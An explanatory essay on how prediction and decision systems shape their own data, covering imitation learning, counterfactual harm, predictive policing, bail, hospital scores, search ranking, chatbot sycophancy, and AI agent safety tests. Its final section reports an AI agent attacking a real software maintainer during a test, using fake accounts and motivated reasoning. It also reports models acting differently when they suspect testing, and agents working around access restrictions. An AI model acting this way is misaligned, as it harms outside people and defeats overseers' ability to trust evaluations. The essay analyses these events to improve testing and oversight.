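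An analyst cannot learn the true $\Gamma$ from the records. They can ask doctors how much their unrecorded impressions matter, or raise $\Gamma$ until the conclusion changes and then judge whether an influence that strong is plausible.

### An agent's own actions as evidence

A program that learns by imitating doctors faces a related problem. Suppose doctors test patients' kidneys before prescribing the newer blood thinner and give it only to the half whose kidneys are healthy. The test results are not in the records. The drug harms 2% of patients with healthy kidneys and would harm 40% of the rest. A model trained to predict the next entry in these records correctly learns that harm follows 2% of prescriptions. If the hospital lets the model prescribe without a kidney test, the drug will harm 21% of the patients who get it, but the model will still predict 2%.

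Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion. A doctor's prescription is evidence about the patient's kidneys because the doctor has seen the test. The model's own prescription is not, because the model hasn't. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observed result, the wrong and right ways to update are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),$$
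$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The first line includes $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would take the action. The second line treats the action as an intervention and omits that factor. The propensities also canceled in the Bayesian bound on harm, because the agent there chose its actions without knowing which theory was true.

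An imitator that makes this mistake can become more confident in an option each time that option fails. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five options, where the best pays off 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best option picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator picks option 3 and gets nothing. That result should divide by three the odds that option 3 is best rather than any given other option. But if the imitator treats its own choice as an expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six, so overall they double.

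In one of three sample runs, an imitator of this kind chose the same wrong option in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. Another run also ended on a wrong option. In the three runs where the program treated its actions as interventions, it tried more options at first and mostly chose the best one by the end.

Language models can make the same error because they predict each word from text that includes their own earlier words. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output enters its later training data as ordinary text, retraining will confirm its errors. The effect is small when the observations reveal the hidden facts anyway. For example, a program that could see the kidney tests would not be misled by its own prescriptions.

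In one proposed training method, the program acts and an expert then shows what they would have done in the same situation. The program learns from the expert's answer and does not treat its own action as evidence about the hidden facts. This requires an expert who knows those facts and is available during training. Learning to act from recorded demonstrations alone was still an open problem when the method was proposed, and more records of the same kind do not solve it. Once the program departs from what the expert did, the record no longer shows what would have followed, and another record that starts with the program's action may come from a patient with different hidden facts.

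### Harm that no experiment can measure

A randomised trial removes hidden confounding and identifies the harm rate of each treatment. It still doesn't show how many people a treatment makes worse off. Suppose 70% of patients do well with a treatment and 60% do well without it. At least two very different populations fit these results:

| What happens to the patient | Population A | Population B |
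|---|---|---|
| Does well either way | 60% | 30% |
| Does well only with treatment | 10% | 40% |
| Does well only without treatment | 0% | 30% |
| Does badly either way | 30% | 0% |

In population A the treatment makes nobody worse off, while in population B it does so to 30%. A trial of any size would give the same results in both, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the share made worse off is identified only if, for every kind of patient, the outcome is certain under at least one of the options. If $p_1$ is the share who do well with the treatment and $p_0$ the share who do well without it, the possible range is

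$$\max(0,\;p_0-p_1)\;\le\;\text{share made worse off}\;\le\;\min(p_0,\;1-p_1).$$

If 70% of patients do well with a treatment and 60% do well without it, the treatment harms between 0 and 30% of patients. It can't harm more than that, because only the 30% who do badly with it could have been better off without it.

Knowing more about the patients narrows the range. Suppose half are young, and 98% of them do well with the treatment and 90% do well without it. Among the old, 42% do well with it and 30% without it. The overall figures are still 70% and 60%, but the treatment can make at most 2% of the young and 30% of the old worse off, so the overall limit falls to 16%.

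### What people's own choices reveal

Records of what people choose for themselves can narrow the range further. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of both men and women survive with the drug and 21% without it. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether or not they choose it. Among women, 27% of those who choose it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

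Among the men, 70% choose the drug and 70% of those survive, so men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men. The trial's survival rate for men given the drug is also 49%, so none of the men who avoid the drug would survive with it. Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 21% of all men, which matches the trial's survival rate for men not given the drug, so none of the men who choose it would survive without it.

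| Men who survive | Would choose the drug | Would avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 70% | 0% |
| Without the drug | 0% | 70% |

The drug would therefore save 49% of all men and kill 21%. By the same calculation, it would save 28% of all women and kill none. From the trial alone, the share killed by the drug could be anywhere from 0 to 21% for each sex.

This subtraction assumes that people in the trial resemble those outside it and respond to the drug in the same way. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that real trials often violate this assumption, because they select healthier patients and because taking part can affect how people respond. The two sources of data also usually give only a range, not an exact answer. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) provides the formulas for that range.

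Tian and Pearl apply those formulas to Mr. B, who survived an illness without taking a drug and is now considering taking it for pain. Among people who chose the drug, 0.2% died, compared with 1.6% of those assigned to it in a trial. Most of the deaths in the trial must therefore have been among people who would normally avoid the drug, as Mr. B had done. His own risk could be as high as 3.1%, almost twice the trial's figure.

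### Should counterfactual harm count?

Mueller and Pearl want doctors and patients to consider *counterfactual harm*, which happens when a person would have done better without the treatment. They compare two drugs that each leave the death rate at 10%. One affects nobody's survival, while the other saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. They argue that if both also relieve pain, some patients would accept the first and refuse the second.

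Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, prefer a definition based on interventions, under which a treatment is harmful if patients with the same relevant features do worse on average with it than without it. An experiment can measure this. They argue that this definition also fits medical ethics better, because doctors who choose between two treatments with equal trial results meet the accepted standard of care, even though some of their patients would have done better on the other treatment. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, add that nobody can observe whether a treatment changed a particular patient's outcome, even afterwards.

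The definitions can lead to different decisions. A rule that counts counterfactual harm might recommend a drug only if

$$P(\text{benefit})>(1+\lambda)\,P(\text{harm}),$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. With $\lambda$ at 2, causing a death counts as much as failing to prevent three. The drug in Mueller and Pearl's example saves 49% of men and kills 21%, so it fails the test. But if doctors withhold it from all men, 79% die, compared with 51% if they give it to all. Sarvet and Stensrud object that the counterfactual approach generally lets more people die.

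Such a rule also depends on which option counts as doing nothing. If men were already taking the drug, withdrawing it would save 21% and kill 49%, so doctors following the same rule would keep prescribing it. When both options are established treatments, neither is an obvious baseline.

Mueller and Pearl replied that without counterfactuals, an analyst would miss the danger to men in their example. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud answer that the analyst can see the danger by dividing the men according to what they would choose for themselves. Taking the drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would avoid it and lowers the rate by the same amount among men who would choose it. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, given the same data, analyses with and without counterfactuals detect harm in exactly the same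 cases. The proof covers whether some harm occurs, but not how much weight that harm should get.

A man's intention is evidence about him, just as a doctor's prescription is evidence about a patient's kidneys, whereas a treatment assigned by coin toss is not. If doctors asked each man what he would choose and followed his answer, 70% of men would survive, more than under any rule that treats them all alike. Mueller and Pearl note that survival would reach 70% if researchers could find a marker for the men whom the drug would kill, and in their example the men's own choices are that marker.

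If no such marker exists, the dispute is about values. People can agree that a drug lowers the death rate but disagree about whether a death it causes should weigh more than one it prevents. Those who give it more weight need some knowledge of counterfactual harm, but a range can be enough. The trial data for men are consistent with a harm rate of 0 to 21%, and with $\lambda$ at 2 the drug passes only if the rate is below 14%, so those data don't settle the question. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) points out that the range is narrow enough to justify treatment in another data set, which Dawid and Senn had used to show that counterfactual harm remains unidentified. The paper also shows that, with an additional assumption, a trial alone can justify treatment at this $\lambda$ if the average benefit exceeds a third. The drug's average benefit is 28 percentage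 points, just short of that.

### What an agent's behavior shows about harm

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply similar bounds to what an observer can infer about the harm an AI agent expects its actions to cause. They assume the agent behaves as if it had an internal model of cause and effect, picks the action with the best expected result, and correctly predicts what each action does in its familiar environment. The observer sees the actions and results but not the model.

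Suppose such an agent takes an action that works out well 70% of the time, when the default would work out well 60% of the time. Its internal model could match either population A or population B, since both predict the same results. The counterfactual harm that the agent expects to cause could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 30%, and the observer can't narrow that range by watching longer. The formula printed in the paper gives 30% to 60%, but that is the range for the share of cases that would turn out well either way. The paper's own definition of harm leads to Kallus's bounds, which give 0 to 30%.

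These bounds concern the agent's expectations. They match the bounds on actual counterfactual harm only because the agent is assumed to predict the results of its actions correctly. If it doesn't, the observer can learn less from its behavior in this setting about what it expects, and has to allow for a wider range.

An agent's behavior in a familiar environment can reveal even less about what it will do elsewhere. In another example, Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, where blood pressure also affects the result. They construct two internal models the AI might have, both of which fit every observation equally well. The hospital then plans to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a second drug. Under one model, the first treatment would succeed in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. Under the other model,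 the first would succeed in 80% and the second in 40%. An observer therefore can't tell which treatment the AI would choose. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behavior doesn't rule out any choice if the environment changes in a way that nobody can describe. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, as does knowing how the new environment differs from the old one.

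## Observations of deployed prediction and decision systems

Police forces, courts, hospitals and technology companies already use systems that shape their own records. Some studies observe these systems in use. Others use real records to simulate how people might have reacted to a prediction, so their results depend on the assumed reaction.

### Patrols that return to where they found crime

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. The crimes that officers discover on patrol then enter the records used for the next forecast. The best-known study of this loop, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), is a simulation using data from Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac first compared drug arrests with drug use estimated from a national health survey. Arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as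 elsewhere, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. They then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a leading vendor, on the city's 2011 drug crime records. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, though the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

They also assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records used for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted places and others kept widening.

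No officer in Oakland followed these forecasts. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent reviews are rare because vendors have not released their raw data. Others objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the study's data were also a version of Oakland's crime reports. The comparison with the health survey is good evidence that police records poorly reflected where people used drugs. The speed of the feedback is much less certain, because it depends on the assumed 20%.

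*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that a feedback loop in predictive policing can run away. Its model has one officer and two regions. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in region A and a black ball for each one in region B. Every day, the officer goes to the region that matches the colour of a randomly drawn ball. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

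If both regions have the same crime rate, each region's share of patrols settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime. This can take a very long time. If neither region gets a lucky advantage, A still gets about 22% of the patrols by the time the police have found a million crimes in B.

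The hospital program in earlier sections avoids a drug after observing harm, whereas these patrols return to places where they found harm. The error comes from counting crimes without counting visits. In this model, patrols never stop visiting region A occasionally, so dividing the crimes found in each region by the number of visits there would eventually give both crime rates.

Ensign and colleagues' remedy works on a similar principle and only changes the data that go into the software. It discards each discovered crime with a probability equal to that region's share of the patrols. Suppose both regions have a crime rate of 10% and A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. The police find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of the first group and 10% of the second leaves nine in each. In general, if A gets a share $x$ of the patrols and the crime rates are $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the expected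 additions per day are

$$x(1-x)\lambda_A\quad\text{and}\quad(1-x)x\lambda_B,$$

which are in the right proportion whatever $x$ is. This is a form of importance weighting in which the share of patrols is the propensity. In 300 simulated years with PredPol's algorithm and Oakland data, the forecasts varied wildly between runs without the remedy. With it, they fluctuated around the correct ratio.

Crimes that residents report also weaken the feedback loop, because these reports don't depend on where the police go. In a comparison of the two Oakland regions with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should get 56.7% of the patrols. If the system counts only crimes that police discover, that region ends up with all the patrols. If reported crimes have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it about 60%.

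That calculation assumes residents report crime at the true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, in which case their remedy may fail. If people in one region distrust the police and seldom call them, knowing each region's share of patrols does not reveal how many crimes went unreported. Even a randomised field trial, such as the one in Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, only compares arrests with and without the software, so it can't detect a bias present in both.

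### What lenient judges reveal

Bail records lack outcomes for people whom judges kept in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied whether an algorithm could make better pretrial release decisions than judges. To address the missing outcomes, they relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random and some judges release many more people than others.

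Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of those released fail to return for trial. A strict judge with 1,000 similar defendants releases 700, of whom 56 fail to return. The analyst starts with the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all on record, and uses the algorithm's ranking to pick the riskiest 200 to jail. If 50 of the 90 who failed to return are in that group, 40 failures remain among the 700 still free. Following the algorithm would release as many people as the strict judge did, with 16 fewer failures to return.

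This method can only test policies that jail more people than the lenient judge did. Nobody knows what the 100 defendants that judge jailed would have done, so if the court released everyone, the share who fail to return could be anywhere from 9% to 19%. The strict judge's records alone would give a range of 5.6% to 35.6%, so the lenient judge's decisions supply much of the missing overlap. The lenient judge may also have jailed some dangerous defendants for reasons nobody recorded, and an algorithm working alone would not have that information.

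An analyst can get a single figure by extrapolating. In the example, the failure rate among released defendants is 8% for the strict judge and 10% for the lenient one. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would be 11% for a judge who released everyone, but the analyst cannot confirm from the data that it would. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) also use the near-random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes, and report that their corrected algorithms predict misconduct more accurately.

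Kleinberg and colleagues simulated their comparison on real records, in which no judge had seen the algorithm's advice. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied live courts, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased the number of lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects a judge's reputation if a released defendant is later arrested for violence. If so, judges respond to the recommendation itself as well as to the risk it reports, an effect that a simulation on old decisions would not capture. The recommendations also change the court's future data, because when judges release more marginal defendants, the court learns more about how such people behave.

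### Risk scores that learn from the care they prompt

Hospitals regularly update their risk scores, often with records from patients whose doctors had seen the old score. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can make the new score less accurate. In one example, a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission. Suppose the risk is 30% with the drug and 10% without it. Alerted by the score, doctors take 80% of the patients off the drug. But the score uses information from before that decision, so the training data still list all these patients as taking it. Their admission rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%, or 14%. A new score trained on these data estimates the drug's extra risk at four percentage points instead of 20, and doctors who trust it will leave more patients on the drug.

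When a score is updated repeatedly, it can settle or swing between two values, as can other predictions that change outcomes. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the score can lead to worse performance once doctors act on it. A hospital might then reject the better method because it appears to perform worse.

Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of such losses by simulation, using 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American institutions. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (I.M. Matters, 2023), a summary from the American College of Physicians, reports the results as losses of specificity, the share of unharmed patients whom a model correctly leaves unflagged.

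| What the simulated hospital did | Loss |
|---|---|
| Retrained a model that predicts death after using it | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Built a model that predicts death after using one that predicts kidney injury | 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Used both models at once | Each cut the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If a model's specificity fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, false alarms would double, from 20% to 40% of the patients who would not have come to harm. The second row shows that one model's success can make another less accurate. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so a new model trained on data from patients who survived with failing kidneys underestimates the risk of death from that condition. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" and urges hospitals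 to track which patients a prediction has affected.

The admissions were real, but the researchers simulated the models' effect on care, so nobody observed these losses in a working hospital. I.M. Matters mentions one live failure. Sepsis alerts changed so much during the first wave of COVID-19 that one hospital temporarily switched them off. This happened because patients and care had changed, not because of feedback from the alerts.

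Retraining is the usual response to changes of that kind, and it can work. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replays emergency department records from 2018 to 2023. Retraining the model every six months raised its average accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9%. But in a replay, the predictions can't influence anyone's care. When a live model's accuracy falls, the hospital has to find out whether the patients changed or the staff prevented the predicted harm. As with the blood pressure warnings, successful treatment can make an unchanged model look worse. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reproduces this effect in a simulation based on a published hospital model.

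### Leaving some patients unscored

One solution is to keep a group of patients whose care the score does not influence. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, call this group a holdout set. The hospital trains each new score only on these patients, whose outcomes the old score did not affect. The set must be large enough to train a good score for everyone else, but the patients in it go without the score's benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give methods for finding the best size and try them on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

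Suppose 100,000 patients arrive between updates and 5% come to harm without a score. A perfect score would reduce this to 4%, and a score trained on $n$ patients adds $10/n$ to that rate. With $n$ patients held out, the expected number of harms is

$$0.05\,n+(100{,}000-n)\left(0.04+\frac{10}{n}\right).$$

| Patients held out | Expected harms among all 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,190 |
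| 50,000 | 4,510 |

The best number of patients to hold out is 10,000. With only 1,000 held out, the score is no better than having no score. The best number grows with the square root of the total number of patients, so a hospital system with ten times as many patients would need to hold out only about three times as many.

At the best size, 500 people in the holdout set come to harm, 90 more than if their doctors had seen the new score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call the approach safe because it protects the score from bias, even though it leads to this additional harm. Before anyone knows whether a score helps, holding patients out is much like running a randomised trial and has the same justification. That justification weakens once the benefit is clear, but the hospital still needs new unscored patients for every update.

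Exempting the sickest patients from the holdout set would reduce the harm, but it would also remove the overlap for those patients, leaving the next score with no clean data about them. A holdout set can also fail because doctors who see scores for most of their patients may learn what the score responds to and treat the unscored patients accordingly. Those patients' outcomes then no longer show what happens without the score.

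### Moving a search result down the page

An experiment on a live system can measure how strongly people react to it, which a simulation has to assume. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this for online search in *An engine not a camera*. They recruited 85 people who used Google or Bing as usual with a browser extension that rearranged the search results at random. The extension took about 40 milliseconds per search, too little for most people to notice. Over five months it recorded 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

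Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its normal place, 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and about 16% when swapped with the third. People saw a randomly chosen arrangement, so position must have caused the difference. Advertisements and shopping boxes added to the effect. In searches where a shopping box normally appears, the top result got 66% fewer clicks when it was one place lower on a page with advertisements and boxes than when it was in its usual place on a page without them.

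The researchers wanted to measure *performative power*, the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by acting differently. The experiment gives a lower bound, because the platform could choose arrangements that the extension didn't test.

In every arrangement of Google's top three results, the one shown first got the most clicks. Clicks alone would therefore appear to support almost any ranking a search engine used, much as a model retrained on data it has influenced can confirm its own predictions. The clicks partly reflected quality, because Google's usual top result did better in first place than the usual second or third result did there. Randomly swapping results separates the effect of quality from that of position.

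The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the participants may not be typical users. In its competition case against Google, however, the European Commission found an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, which makes the result more credible. Each change lasted for only one search. If a search engine permanently put worse results on top, people might learn to scroll past them. The experiment measured influence over clicks, so it doesn't show whether that influence harmed anyone.

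### Approval from people a chatbot has influenced

OpenAI also ran a live comparison before it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why this did not prevent the release of a version that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

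The updated model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. It completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and feedback had led it to change the model's instructions. It began withdrawing the update on Monday.

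A comparison between two versions can show which one users prefer, but that may not be the one that harms them less. Like a small drug trial, it can also miss rare harms. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, so a fault that seriously harmed one user in 10,000 would seriously harm 50,000 people after a full release.

OpenAI published no figures on how many people the update harmed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's claims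 of persecution. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on one.

These second figures are probably too low, because each conversation was analysed separately and a user who later regrets following advice may never return to mention it. The classifier also makes mistakes, although more than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

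Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average only when the signs of harm were distorted actions or value judgements, and users in these conversations often expressed regret. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings in response to harm mainly when they have recognised it.

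Such ratings can fail to identify the harm rate. Suppose 80% of unharmed users approve of a conversation. Harmed users who don't notice the harm approve 90% of the time, because the chatbot agreed with them, and those who do notice approve 20% of the time. If one harmed user in seven notices, harmed users also approve 80% of the time. Overall approval is then 80% whether the chatbot harms nobody or half its users, and collecting more ratings would not distinguish these cases. If fewer than one in seven notice, approval rises with the harm rate. A more persuasive chatbot could have this effect by making its mistakes harder to notice.

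Users in Sharma and colleagues' study rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer, so the study doesn't prove that disempowering answers cause higher ratings. Training also may not pass the problem on in full. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the answers it scored highest left the share of disempowering ones almost unchanged, so the model neither strongly rewarded nor discouraged them.

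The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. One possible explanation is that people submitted fewer ratings about ordinary errors as the models improved. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and another 600 are complaints about errors. If the complaints fall by half, the disempowering share rises from 2% to 2.9%, although there are still only 20 disempowering conversations.

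A company could avoid this last problem by studying a random sample of conversations instead of those that users choose to rate. It could also contact the same users some weeks later to learn of regrets that came after the rating. Users would not recognize the false beliefs they still hold, so someone outside the conversation would have to check those against the facts.

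## Tests and incidents with AI agents

An AI agent here means a language model that works through long tasks with software tools. Such an agent may detect signs of a test and act differently, whereas a search ranking or a hospital risk score works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The result of a safety test can therefore depend partly on how the agent interprets the situation, so the agent shapes test data too.

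### An attack during a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

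Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief drove the attack by replaying the episode without internet access. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

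Many of Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were not evidence. In 21% of its answers, it pointed out that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 2%, it cited its own posts. The imitator that mistook its own choices for an expert's made a similar error. Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on, but in 18 of 25 runs a second model judged that what Mythos 5 had observed in the meantime suggested the maintainer was real.

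All the invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued were reasons for the model to carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they don't know enough about its training to confirm this.

### Fewer attacks and more recognised tests

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

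| Model | Runs | Share with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 500 | 0% |

Some of the low figures are weak evidence of restraint. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its written reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its working notes in 153 of 200 runs, and longer runs might have contained more attacks.

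Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But Anthropic's newer models also raised the possibility that someone was testing their *alignment*, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended, far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the improvement.

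A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose a model takes a share $\rho$ of the test runs for tests. It attacks at rate $a$ in those runs and at rate $b$ in the runs it takes for real work. The attack rate that the testers measure is

$$m=\rho a+(1-\rho)b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b\le\frac{m}{1-\rho}.$$

In real use, models seem to take most situations for real. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in only 0.76% of its internal traffic. The rate that matters in real use is therefore close to $b$, but testers observe $m$. Mythos 5.1 attacked in one run out of 300. If we treat that as its exact rate and the model never took a run for a test, $b$ is 0.3%. But if it took some runs for tests, $b$ could be higher, because the attack could have come in one of the remaining runs. It could be as high as 3.3% if the model took 90%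 of the runs for tests, 33% if it took 99% for tests, and 100% if it took all but one for tests.

Running the same tests more often would estimate $m$ more precisely but would not narrow this range. Opus 5.5 never attacked in 300 runs, so its attack rate in such tests is below 1% at 95% confidence, or below 3% if we count the three runs of each scenario as one observation. Neither bound limits $b$ if the model recognised every test.

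A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack more freely than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% figure is especially hard to interpret.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Testers could try to measure $\rho$, but the result depends on how they ask the model. Mythos 5 seldom mentioned during its work that it was in an alignment test, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases. The question itself may have prompted the suspicion. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. For this reason, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests from its October 2025 report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes. The model had often remarked that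 it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it was also aware of this in other runs without saying so.

Testers can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by taking a set of scenarios, making a random half look as much like ordinary work as possible, and leaving obvious clues in the rest. This is more reliable than comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, because those two groups of scenarios may differ in other ways. Suppose Opus 5.5 attacks in none of 300 obvious tests. If it also attacks in none of 300 disguised ones, recognition is a poor explanation for its good record, provided the disguise worked. If it attacks in 180 of the disguised ones, its good record came from recognising tests. There is already some evidence that recognition affects behaviour. According to Upstox, a news page that summarises Anthropic's report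 on the earlier Opus 4.6, that model generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected it was being watched, and Anthropic called the effect moderate.

It is hard to tell whether a model has recognised a disguised test. Testers could build scenarios from records of real work, which should contain fewer giveaways. Researchers with access to a model's internals could look for a signal that appears when the model believes it is being tested, suppress that signal, and see whether the attack rate rises. Anthropic could also train two copies of one model, with and without the newer alignment training, and compare them in scenarios that both recognise as tests equally often. AISI can't make that last comparison without Anthropic's help.

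Careful observation of real use would measure $b$ more directly, but people would then bear the harm, and someone would have to notice it.

### Harm found late

AISI discovered the July attack because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Other cases took much longer to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three. In August, the company found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed.

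Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but less so than it may seem from the number of transcripts. If the search catches each incident with probability $s$, it catches all four known ones with probability $s^4$, which is below 5% when $s$ is under 47%. At 95% confidence, the search could be missing about half of all such incidents, or more if the known ones were easier to find than the rest.

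Milder cases surfaced in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool

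Anthropic says the cases it had identified by then had minimal impact, and it considers them much less severe than the break-ins. More cases may still come to light, as the January incident did in August.

Because incidents can take time to surface, a count of known incidents is a lower bound on the number that have occurred. Delays also distort comparisons between models. Suppose each model causes ten incidents a month and every incident takes two months to surface. A model released six months ago then has 40 known incidents out of 60, and one released two months ago has none out of 20. The newer model looks safer, though both cause incidents at the same rate. To compare them fairly, the company would have to count incidents from the same number of months after each release, and wait until most of those incidents had surfaced.

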